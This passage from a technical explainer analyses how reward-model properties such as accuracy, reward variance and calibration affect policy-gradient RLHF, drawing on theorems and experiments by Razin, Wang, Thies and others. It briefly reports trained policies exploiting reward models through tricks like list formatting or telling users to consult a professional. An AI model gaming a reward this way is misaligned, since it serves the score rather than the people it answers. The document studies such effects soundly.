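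Some errors that lower a reward model's accuracy even improve training. Suppose the starting policy gives an excellent answer (gold reward 1) with probability 0.01, a mediocre answer (0.5) with probability 0.30, and bad answers (0) the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.16. The upward push on the excellent answer is 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, and the push on the mediocre answer is 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102, twelve times as strong. Training with a perfectly accurate reward will first make the policy mediocre, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay stuck there for an arbitrarily long time. Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0. The average falls to 0.01, the push on the excellent answer rises slightly to 0.0099, and the mediocre answer loses probability.

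Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build versions of accuracy that weight each error by the harm it is expected to do. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the weighted versions usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. Computing them also requires the policy's probability of writing each response, which no fixed benchmark contains.

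## Reward variance: how far apart the policy's own responses are scored

A reward model can put every response in the right order and still give the training algorithm very little to work with. In the analysis by Shang and colleagues, a response whose score is close to the policy's average r̄ gets almost no push in either direction, and this can be true of every response the policy is likely to write. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores of those responses lie. Razin and colleagues define it for a prompt x as

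$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where y and y′ are independent samples from the policy. The right-hand form uses the squared size of each score gap, where accuracy uses only the sign, so reward variance ignores whether the gap points the right way.

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. The four responses in the accuracy example have scores of 2.0, 2.3, 0.4 and −1.0. The variance is 1.76 for a policy that writes all four equally often, but 0.02 for one that writes only the first two. Estimating reward variance requires samples from the policy but no labels, so it takes much less work than measuring accuracy on the same responses. Razin and colleagues used ten responses to each of 500 prompts.

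### From small variance to slow training

Policy-gradient training follows the gradient of the expected reward. For one prompt, and without the KL penalty, this gradient is

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))\, \nabla \log \pi(y|x)\big].$$

Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes y more probable, and the factor in front of it is y's advantage. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes:

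$$\|g(x)\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y}[r(x,y)]} \cdot \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y}\|\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\|^2}.$$

This short proof comes from *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents. The second factor depends only on the policy. If the variance is small, the gradient must also be small, however well the reward model orders the responses, and the objective is nearly flat around the current policy.

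Wang and colleagues also measured the effect by sorting training prompts into six groups by reward variance and computing the gradients separately for each group. The gradient from the reward grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus (a term that encourages varied output) was about the same in every group. So on low-variance prompts, most of the update comes from terms that don't measure response quality.

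A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, since a hiker on level ground may be a few steps from a steep slope. Razin and colleagues rule this out in their first theorem. They show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well, so the gradient can't grow quickly. Let t_γ be the time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by γ. Then, with scores between −1 and 1,

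$$t_\gamma \ge \frac{\min\{1 - e^{-\gamma/9},\; 1 - e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8 L^2 J^2} \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot|x')}[r(x',y)]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where π₀ is the starting policy, x′ ranges over the training prompts, L is the maximum length of a response and J is the largest sensitivity of the policy's logits to its parameters during training. (Without a KL penalty, the second term in the minimum is 1.) The reward whose rise is being timed can be the reward model's score or the gold reward.

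Because of the exponent, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time by a factor of ten. The constant in front is tiny for real language models. With responses of up to 512 tokens, the denominator is more than two million times J², so developers can't use the bound to predict how long a run will take. Although low variance guarantees slow progress, progress can also be slow when variance is high.

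### Accurate but slow

Suppose a policy writes responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and almost never writes D. Two reward models score all four responses. One gives A, B and C similar scores, and the other gives them scores that are far apart.

| Response | Probability | Gold reward | Compressed scores | Spread-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
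| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| D | almost 0 | 0.0 | −1 | 0.5 |

The compressed scores put all six pairs in the right order, and their variance is about 0.00007. The spread-out scores get only three of the six pairs right, namely the ones that include A, but their variance is about 0.137, roughly 2,000 times as large. If each response has its own logit, the gold reward starts rising at the rate

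$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r^*(y) - \bar r^*\big)\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

which is 0.00096 for the compressed scores and 0.037 for the spread-out ones. The less accurate reward model improves the policy about 39 times as fast at first.

The second theorem of Razin and colleagues shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes t_γ, now measured on the gold reward, arbitrarily large. There is also a reward model with an accuracy of at most 2/M, where M is the number of possible responses, for which t_γ is at most of order 1/π₀(y⁺|x). Here y⁺ is a response whose gold reward exceeds the starting average by more than γ. The inaccurate reward model gives the top score to y⁺, the response that training needs to find. It gives every other response a low score and orders all the other pairs wrongly, so with 1,000 possible responses its accuracy is at most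 0.2%.

In the theorem's general version, there are reward models that train a policy quickly and others that train it slowly at almost every level of accuracy, so high accuracy doesn't imply slow training. The result applies only to policy-gradient training. For best-of-N, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

The third theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy being trained. Take two excellent responses, and let one reward model give a score of 1 to the first and −1 to everything else, while another does the same for the second. A policy that already writes the first response fairly often improves quickly under the first reward model, but it can take arbitrarily long to improve under the second, because almost all of its responses score −1. The reverse is true for a policy that favours the second response,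 even if both policies start with the same average gold reward.

The first theorem covers any policy that generates text token by token. The second and third assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable logit for every complete response to every prompt, so nothing it learns about one response carries over to another. Their fast cases also require a small enough KL coefficient. All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses.

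### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, supplied the gold reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs ArmoRM had labelled. The models differed in the share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, whose pairs consisted of the policy's own responses. Pairs for the remaining prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The researchers made a sixth reward model by multiplying the gold scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt.

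They then divide each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, which puts all the models on one scale. Every model's total variance is therefore 1, and the reward variance they report is the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
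|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Gold scores, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gold (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After one epoch, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.834 with the gain in gold reward. The correlation was −0.283 for on-policy accuracy and −0.507 for off-policy accuracy. The best predictor was the plain average of variance and accuracy (on-policy and off-policy pairs pooled), at 0.940. The shrunken gold model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training with some of the trained reward models raised gold reward more than training with the gold reward did, although the gold reward they achieved levelled off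 sooner and could later fall. Accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less drift from the starting policy.

These correlations are based on only six reward models, the five trained ones and the shrunken one. That number is inferred from the published rank correlations, whose values are possible only with six models. With six independent observations, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.07 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.834, and about −0.89 to 0.69 for the correlation of −0.283.

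The contrast between variance and on-policy accuracy also depends entirely on the shrunken model, which the researchers built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. The two measures rank the five trained models in the same order and have a correlation of 0.999, so they would predict those models' gold gains equally well. The shrunken model proves that the two measures can rank models differently, but it doesn't show how often they do so for reward models trained in the ordinary way. Even this model didn't have the lowest gold gain after one epoch. The published rank correlations fit only one order of gold gains, in which it is fifth and the model trained without on-policy pairs is sixth.

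The main experiment also gave variance its best result. Razin and colleagues report four variations with the smaller Pythia-1B, again with six reward models each:

| Setting | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | On-policy accuracy and gold gain | Variance plus accuracy and gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
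| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

Variance predicted the proxy gain (the rise in the score used for training) well in nearly every case, as the theory implies. Its correlation with the gold gain was much weaker in all four variations, and in one of them on-policy accuracy did better. The average of the two was the best predictor in every row, though all of the measures were weak predictors in the third. Razin and colleagues attribute the weak results in that row to the reward models' similarity, because the five trained models had variances between 0.685 and 0.755, which left little variation to correlate with the gain.

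### Public reward models

A developer normally picks from existing reward models instead of building one with a chosen variance. Razin and colleagues took four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9 and used each to train six policies for two epochs. The table shows results for the three smallest policies. Each cell gives the reward variance, then the gain in gold reward.

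| Reward model (RewardBench score) | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | 0.528, 0.148 | 0.562, 0.278 | 0.323, 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | 0.405, 0.176 | 0.500, 0.280 | 0.261, 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | 0.544, 0.173 | 0.600, 0.320 | 0.299, 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | 0.549, 0.108 | 0.644, 0.274 | 0.336, 0.101 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with all six policies, and the score it assigned rose the most in every run. It never produced the largest gain in gold reward and produced the smallest with four of the six policies, so a developer who chose by variance alone would have picked the worst or nearly the worst of the four reward models each time. Its on-policy accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.68, while the other three were at 0.70 or above. With Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance had the largest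 average gain, though its lead over RM-Tulu-V2-8B was well within the variation between runs.

As the third theorem predicts, the best reward model changed with the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly best for Llama-3.2-1B but had the smallest gain of the four reward models for that model's Instruct version. The differences were mostly modest, though, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest average gain for all three larger policies, so the ranking depended only partly on the policy.

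### Score scale and GRPO's division

Multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c². It also multiplies the gradient by c, which without a KL penalty has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by c. If a reward model's variance is low only because all its scores are small, a developer can fix this by scaling them up. The proof of the second theorem uses a reward model of this kind, with every score in a narrow band just above zero, though Razin and colleagues note that the band isn't essential. An accurate reward model can also have low variance because most of its range separates responses that the policy never writes, as the compressed model above does with D.

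They put all the reward models on a common scale to keep such differences out of their comparisons, but the choice of scale can itself affect the results. The arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves in each prompt's scores can raise the total variance, which lowers the share that lies within prompts. Only about a quarter of ArmoRM's variance lies within prompts, and dividing its scores by a large overall standard deviation may explain some of its slow start as a teacher. The last of the Pythia-1B variations instead divides each reward model's scores by their typical spread within a prompt. Variance on the original scale still predicted the proxy gain (correlation 0.936), so step size can't be the whole explanation. The correlation with the gold gain, 0.279 across six models, is too weak to support any conclusion.

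Razin and colleagues also tried multiplying all the scores by a constant, and in preliminary experiments this didn't change the trends. They point out that when the true gradient is small, an estimate from a few responses can be mostly noise, which multiplication amplifies along with the signal. Their optimiser, Adam, may be another reason. It divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a constant factor on all the scores largely cancels.

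GRPO goes further, because it divides by the standard deviation separately for each prompt. The advantages then have a variance of 1 on every prompt, whatever the reward model. In the example with responses A to D, dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation under the policy changes the initial rate of gold improvement to 0.115 for the compressed scores and 0.100 for the spread-out ones. The accurate reward model is now slightly faster instead of 39 times slower. But this fix is fragile. If D turns up once in a group of eight, the group's standard deviation jumps from about 0.008 to 0.5, and the difference in advantage between A and C shrinks from 2.4 to 0.04. The first theorem assumes a fixed reward, so it doesn't show whether reward variance still matters under GRPO, which rescales the reward for every group.

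Razin and colleagues repeated the public-model experiment with GRPO on the three small policies. Reward models with higher variance still mostly produced larger proxy gains. With Llama-3.2-1B, the proxy gain rose from 0.51 for the reward model with the lowest variance to 1.03 for the one with the highest. The gold gain did not follow the variance. With Llama-3.2-1B, all four reward models produced gold gains between 0.274 and 0.290, a smaller spread than across repeated runs with a single reward model.

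These runs are hard to read as support for the theory because the listed training settings sample only two responses per prompt. With two responses, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the higher-scoring one a fixed positive advantage and the lower-scoring one an equal negative one, no matter how far apart their scores were, so the policy learns only which response scored higher. If the proxy gain still tracks the variance, the cause must be something that tends to accompany high variance, such as a preference for a feature that the policy can easily produce more of.

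### Why dividing by the standard deviation can help

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang et al., 2026) gives a theoretical account of when GRPO's division is useful. It studies tasks with checkable answers, where the reward is 1 for the single correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the reward variance is p(1−p). For a policy whose logits are linear in its parameters, the paper proves that the gradient on a prompt is at most 2X·p(1−p) and the curvature of the objective is at most 4X²·p(1−p), where X depends on the features that describe the prompt's possible answers.

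Where the reward variance is low, the objective therefore has both a small gradient and low curvature. Curvature limits how far an optimiser can safely step before its gradient stops being valid, so low curvature allows longer steps. GRPO lengthens the steps on these prompts by dividing by the standard deviation, which in effect gives each prompt its own learning rate.

The division only partly cancels the effect of low variance. The limit on the gradient becomes 2X·√(p(1−p)), which still shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. When the success rate falls from 50% to 1%, the limit falls 25-fold without the division and five-fold with it. In the example above, the division restored the full signal because the likely responses differed in quality and the reward model had only compressed their scores. But on a prompt that the policy almost always fails, nearly all of its responses are equally wrong,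 and rescaling can't create a difference between them.

The division improves the guaranteed rate of convergence if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. For a single prompt, this corresponds to a success rate below 20% or above 80%. The proof assumes exact gradients and prompts whose gradients don't interfere with each other. On the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, Ge and colleagues found that dividing prompt by prompt beat both no division and a single global division for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The advantage appeared in the middle of training, when the variances of different prompts had diverged. With 7 billion parameters, they found no statistically distinguishable difference between the methods.

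### What the division does to noise

Exact gradients hide a cost of normalising. Wang and colleagues, the RAGEN-2 researchers, consider rewards with a random part, as in a game where the same move sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Let σ² be the variance of that random part. They prove that when GRPO estimates the gradient for a prompt from n responses, the mean squared error is at least

$$\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}_y[r(x,y)]} \cdot \mathbb{E}_y\|\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\|^2.$$

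With σ² fixed, the lower bound on the error rises as the reward variance falls. The ratio never exceeds 1, because the variance in the denominator includes σ². Suppose σ² is 0.01 on each of three prompts. If real differences between responses contribute a variance of 0.09 on the first prompt, noise makes up 10% of the total. If they contribute 0.01 on the second, noise makes up half, and if they contribute 0.001 on the third, it makes up 91%. The division gives the advantages the same overall size on all three prompts, even the one where they are mostly noise. Without it, noise would add the same variance of 0.01 on each prompt.

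For most reward models this bound is zero, because they always give the same response the same score and so have σ² = 0. The result applies to noisy environments and to generative reward models that sample their verdicts. A deterministic reward model can still make errors that vary from response to response, and GRPO's division enlarges those too, but measuring reward variance can't separate them from real differences in quality.

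Wang and colleagues responded to the problem by discarding low-variance prompts. At each step they ranked the prompts by variance and kept the highest-ranked ones that together made up a set share of the total, typically 90%. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO, filtering raised its best success rate on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% and on the navigation game FrozenLake from 67.0% to 77.9%, but made almost no difference on two arithmetic tasks. With GRPO, filtering raised the success rate by 9 points on Sokoban and lowered it by 3 on FrozenLake. They found that filtering helps when variance differs widely between prompts, but only wastes data when all the prompts have similar variance.

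In a more direct test, four policies were each trained on a different quarter of the Sokoban prompts, ranked by variance. The policies trained on the two highest-variance quarters reached success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the two lowest. These experiments support the link between variance and learning, but they compare prompts under one reward, which comes from the game rather than from a reward model. They don't show that a developer should prefer a reward model because its variance is higher.

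### Raising the variance on purpose

If low variance slows training, one could try to raise it. Razin and colleagues leave open how best to do so, and suggest training reward models to put a larger margin between chosen and rejected responses. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, instead adjust the scores after the reward model has produced them. Their method, GRPOVI, takes a group of responses with scores r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ r_n and probabilities p₁, …, p_n under the policy, and replaces the scores by the values z that maximise

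$$\sum_i p_i z_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i z_i = \sum_i p_i r_i, \quad z_1 \ge z_2 \ge \dots \ge z_n, \quad m \le z_i \le M,$$

where m and M are the lowest and highest scores allowed. Since the mean stays fixed, maximising the average square maximises the variance.

Maximising a convex function under constraints is hard in general, but this problem has a simple solution. Yang and colleagues prove that the maximum lies at a corner of the allowed region, and that at every corner the best responses get M, the worst get m, and any in between share one intermediate value. The algorithm only has to sort the responses and find the two points that divide them into these groups, which adds little computation to a training step.

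Applied to the compressed scores of A, B, C and D, with a range from −1 to 1, the method returns 1, 1, −0.66 and −1. The variance rises from 0.00007 to 0.58, but A and B are now tied, because the constraints keep the order but allow neighbouring scores to become equal. Under the definition of accuracy used by Razin and colleagues, a tie between responses of different quality counts as an error, so accuracy falls from six of six pairs to five of six. The reward no longer distinguishes the best response from the second best, while the gap between B and C grows from 0.01 to 1.66. If the reward model had ordered B and C wrongly by 0.01, the adjustment would have turned a negligible error into a large one.

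Yang and colleagues report that GRPOVI trains significantly more efficiently than ordinary GRPO. This may be due to the changed spacing of the scores rather than their larger variance, which GRPO would cancel when it divides by the standard deviation. In the example, the advantages of A, B and C change from 1.08, −0.12 and −1.32 to 0.65, 0.65 and −1.53. The adjusted scores resemble those from a program that marks answers right or wrong. Yang and colleagues take this as an indirect explanation of why GRPO works well with such rule-based rewards, as in the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

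## Calibration: whether score gaps match preference probabilities

Reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are, but it doesn't show how far apart they should be. The Bradley-Terry model provides a standard by converting each score gap into a preference probability. A reward model is calibrated if these probabilities match observed preferences. For example, among pairs with a gap of 1, people should prefer the higher-scored response 73% of the time. A reward model is overconfident if its gaps imply higher rates than those observed, and underconfident if they imply lower ones.

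### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose people compare the responses in 4,000 pairs, 1,000 at each of four score gaps.

| Score gap | Implied preference rate | Observed preference rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 56.2% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 10.9 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 81.8% | 13.5 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of pairs. Real score gaps vary continuously, so researchers first sort the n pairs into bins B₁ to B_M by implied probability or by gap:

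$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where acc is the observed rate in a bin and conf is the average implied rate. In the table, the ECE is about 0.11.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the implied probability that the higher-scored response wins and o is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. For a group of pairs with the same implied rate c and an observed rate a, this average equals (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term measures miscalibration, and the second is small only if the reward model can tell pairs with a clear preference from pairs that could go either way. The Brier score in the table is 0.221.

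The scores in this example are exactly twice as large as they should be. Halving them makes every implied rate match the observed one, so the ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.207. The ranking and the accuracy of 68.3% don't change. An ECE of 0 is weak evidence of quality by itself, though, because a predictor that always reports the average rate also has an ECE of 0, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) points out. In this example, that predictor would report 68.3% for every pair. Its Brier score would be 0.216, worse than the 0.207 of the halved scores, because it doesn't distinguish between pairs.

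Calibration and accuracy are separate properties, but they often improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares three models with RewardBench accuracies of 69.6%, 81.0% and 90.9% and calibration errors of 26.7%, 10.6% and 5.2%, respectively. It measured calibration on ratings of bad, normal or good instead of on pairs. Some of this relationship is arithmetic, because a reward model that is nearly certain about every pair has an ECE about equal to its error rate. Any gain in accuracy therefore lowers its ECE, even if it stays just as certain.

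The meaning of the observed rate also depends on how the pairs are labeled. If many people judge the same pair, the rate is the share who prefer one response. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes language-model judges trained to predict such shares, and reinforcement learning with the Brier score as the reward gave the best results. Most benchmarks instead have one label per pair and treat it as correct, so the rate is how often the reward model orders similar pairs correctly. A gap of 1 is right for a pair on which 73% of people agree. But if the benchmark treats the majority's choice as correct and the reward model always orders such pairs correctly, the same gap is far too small.

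### When calibration can affect the policy

Best-of-N ignores calibration because it uses only the order of the scores. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, give the probability that it returns response y as N·π(y|x)·C(x,y)^(N−1), where C(x,y) is the share of the policy's responses that score below y. (The formula assumes that no two responses tie.)

Training with a KL penalty is different. The objective has a known solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives along with the Bradley-Terry model:

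$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing one response rather than another by e^(score gap/β). If β = 1 and the scores are calibrated, this factor equals the odds that people prefer the first response. For example, if 73% of people prefer it, the factor is 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7.

In this solution, multiplying all the scores by a constant c has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by c. The reward model in the table, with its doubled scores, leads to the same optimum at β = 0.1 as the calibrated version does at β = 0.05. Developers tune β anyway, so they correct for this error without needing to measure it. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the optimum, because the probabilities for each prompt must sum to 1.

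A scale error that differs between prompts is harder to fix. Suppose a pair of responses to a coding question and a pair of responses to a request for advice should each have a gap of 1, but the reward model gives the advice pair a gap of 3. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by 2.7 for the coding pair and by 20 for the advice pair. Setting β to 3 corrects the factor for the advice pair but reduces the factor for the coding pair to 1.4, so no single β suits both prompts. The same problem arises within a prompt if the reward model exaggerates the gaps among good responses but not among poor ones.

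ECE can miss this kind of error. Suppose that at a gap of 1 the higher-scored response wins 85% of coding pairs and 61% of advice pairs. With equal numbers of each, the pooled rate is 73%, which is what a gap of 1 implies, so the ECE is 0. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cancellation in weather forecasts, where a 30% chance of rain can be right on average even though it rains on 20% of such days in one season and 40% in another. Changing β can correct a uniform error in scale, which ECE is sensitive to, but not errors that vary between prompts, which ECE can miss.

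The effect of a score gap also depends on β. At the β of 0.05 that Malik and colleagues mostly used, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by e²⁰, or almost half a billion. At the optimum, a response that scores a full point below the best has almost no probability, and only small gaps among the top-scored responses still affect the result. With β = 0, the optimal policy always picks the highest-scored response, as best-of-N does with a very large N. Calibration can then affect only the course of training, through the size of the advantages.

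### Same order, different spacing

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of spacing by changing the gaps between scores without changing their order. They argued that even perfectly calibrated gaps are the wrong reward. Suppose one response beats a reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the Bradley-Terry gap between them is 2.3, so training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by ten. A learned reward model also probably can't distinguish two such responses reliably.

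They propose replacing each score r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a good-enough answer. The new score is the log probability of beating that answer. The factor of ten shrinks to 1.01, while differences among answers well below the reference barely change. The transformation always increases with r, so accuracy within each prompt stays the same.

They tested it with PPO on a small PaLM 2 model, using reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, they set the reference at about the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt. The transformed reward produced policies with higher win rates than the raw scores at every level of KL divergence, according to two separate evaluator models. These policies also relied less on tricks such as formatting every answer as a list or telling the user to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference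 score alone made no difference, as the theory predicts, and applying the log-sigmoid without a prompt-specific reference made results worse.

The transformed scores are badly calibrated by the Bradley-Terry standard. The gap between the two excellent responses is now 0.009, which implies a preference rate of 50.2% instead of 91%. Calibration still matters to the argument, because Wang and colleagues use the raw gaps to calculate the probability of beating the reference. They object only to using those gaps directly as the reward.

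Balashankar and colleagues go further and discard the gaps. They replace each response's score with the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower, estimated from 100 samples per prompt. They call this calibration, but it differs from the property defined above because it spreads the scores evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, however different people would find the responses. Before this step, the relation between score and rank in their helpfulness reward model varied considerably across ten test prompts. With the new scores, PPO achieved a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the best existing methods on summarisation.

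Both experiments improved the policy without changing the ranking of responses to each prompt, so the spacing of scores matters in PPO. But both improvements came from moving away from Bradley-Terry calibration. Limiting the reward for already good responses and giving every prompt a similar range of scores appear to help more than matching the preference odds.

### Calibration error and policy regret

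ECE had almost no relation to policy regret in the flipped-label experiment. Wen and colleagues report Spearman correlations with the drop ratio of 0.173 for best-of-N and 0.063 for PPO, compared with more than 0.65 for accuracy on the same responses. Under best-of-N, the policy from the reward model that ECE ranked first had an average reciprocal rank of 0.364, barely above the 0.31 expected from a random choice. (A low ECE is good and a high drop ratio is good, so a useful ECE should correlate negatively unless the sign is reversed. The paper doesn't state which convention it uses, but both figures are close to zero either way.)

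To compute ECE, they used the gold model to label the better response in each pair, sorted the pairs into bins by the stand-in's score gap, and compared each bin's accuracy with the rate that the Bradley-Terry formula implies. The ECE therefore measures whether a stand-in's confidence matches how often it agrees with the gold model. The gold model's label for a given pair is always the same, however close the two responses are.

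This design makes a strong correlation unlikely. When a quarter of the training labels are flipped, even the clearest preferences are labeled correctly only 75% of the time, so a reward model trained on them should learn gaps of at most about 1.1. How often it agrees with the gold model depends on which of the other nine models serves as gold. The same gaps could be underconfident against one gold model and overconfident against another, and the stand-in with the lowest ECE would be the one whose label noise happened to produce gaps that fit its rate of agreement with the gold model. A penalty on large scores during reward-model training also affected the gaps.

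Their optimisation methods also gave calibration little chance to matter. Calibration can't affect which response best-of-N picks, so a correlation there could arise only if better-calibrated reward models also ranked responses better. They ran PPO without a KL penalty (β = 0), so the optimum depends only on which response has the highest score. The two near-zero correlations are good evidence that ECE is a poor tool for choosing a reward model under these conditions, but they don't test whether scale errors that vary between prompts do harm when training includes a KL penalty.

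### Public reward models on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench

Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Because the benchmark uses a choice among four responses, they extended the pairwise formula so that a response's probability of being best is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of all four exponentiated scores. They excluded the Ties domain and grouped the probabilities for all remaining responses into ten bins.

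Calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with leaderboard rank. The correlation was strongest for focus and safety and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. One proposed explanation is that quality varies by degrees in focus and safety, while a small slip in mathematics or precise instruction following makes an answer entirely wrong, so confidence is less informative there.

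Arithmetic may explain much of the overall correlation. If a reward model puts nearly all its probability on one of the four responses, its pooled ECE is half its error rate, so ranking very confident models by ECE gives the same order as the leaderboard. The formula in the appendix also divides the raw scores without exponentiating them first, which may be only a notation error. If the code did the same, the results would depend on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, and some "probabilities" could be negative. The study trained no policies and leaves the effect of miscalibration on them to future work.

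In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report both a calibration result and a trained policy. They trained the WildReward reward model on 186,000 responses from real chatbot conversations, without preference pairs. They used another language model to infer the user's satisfaction from their next message, on a four-level scale, and trained WildReward to predict that level. Its scores run from 1 to 4, so the raw gaps between them aren't meant to follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

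They therefore applied Platt scaling, which fits two numbers a and b so that σ(a × gap + b) best matches the observed results. They fitted a and b on half of the pairs in the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench, another accuracy benchmark, and measured ECE on the other half. WildReward's ECE was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM. Platt scaling removes a uniform error in scale, so these figures mostly reflect errors that a change of β wouldn't fix. Each figure still pools all the prompts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

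Peng and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each reward model by online DPO. The policy's average over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward and to 60.4 with ArmoRM. Calibration can't have caused this difference, because each training pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scored of eight responses, regardless of the gap between their scores. More accurate ranking is a likelier cause, although which model ranks more accurately depends on the benchmark. ArmoRM scored higher on RewardBench, with 90.4 against 86.0 for the larger of two WildReward models, but much lower on RM-Bench's hard pairs, with 55.8 against 69.7.

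Calibration has a more direct use when a system can send uncertain pairs to another judge. About half of the pairs had a WildReward score gap above 0.2, and accuracy on those pairs was 87%. A developer could send the rest to a stronger model or to a person.

### Calibration during training

The benchmark results apply to fixed responses, but a policy keeps producing new ones during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration on such new responses to mathematics problems. Their reward is the estimated probability that a response's final answer is correct, so it is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers with a reward of 0.8 are right. This kind of calibration doesn't involve comparing two responses.

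They obtained this probability from a 26-billion-parameter model with an output layer trained to choose between named options. They compared it with a judge that used the same base model and prompt but took the probability from ordinary next-word prediction. They applied Platt scaling to both versions, using 1,024 labelled answers written by other models, and then kept the fitted parameters fixed. With each reward, they trained a copy of Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward gaps affected the updates.

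Each run produced 25,600 responses, and a program checked every one against the known answer without showing the result to the policy.

| Reward | ECE in training | Brier score in training | MATH500 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
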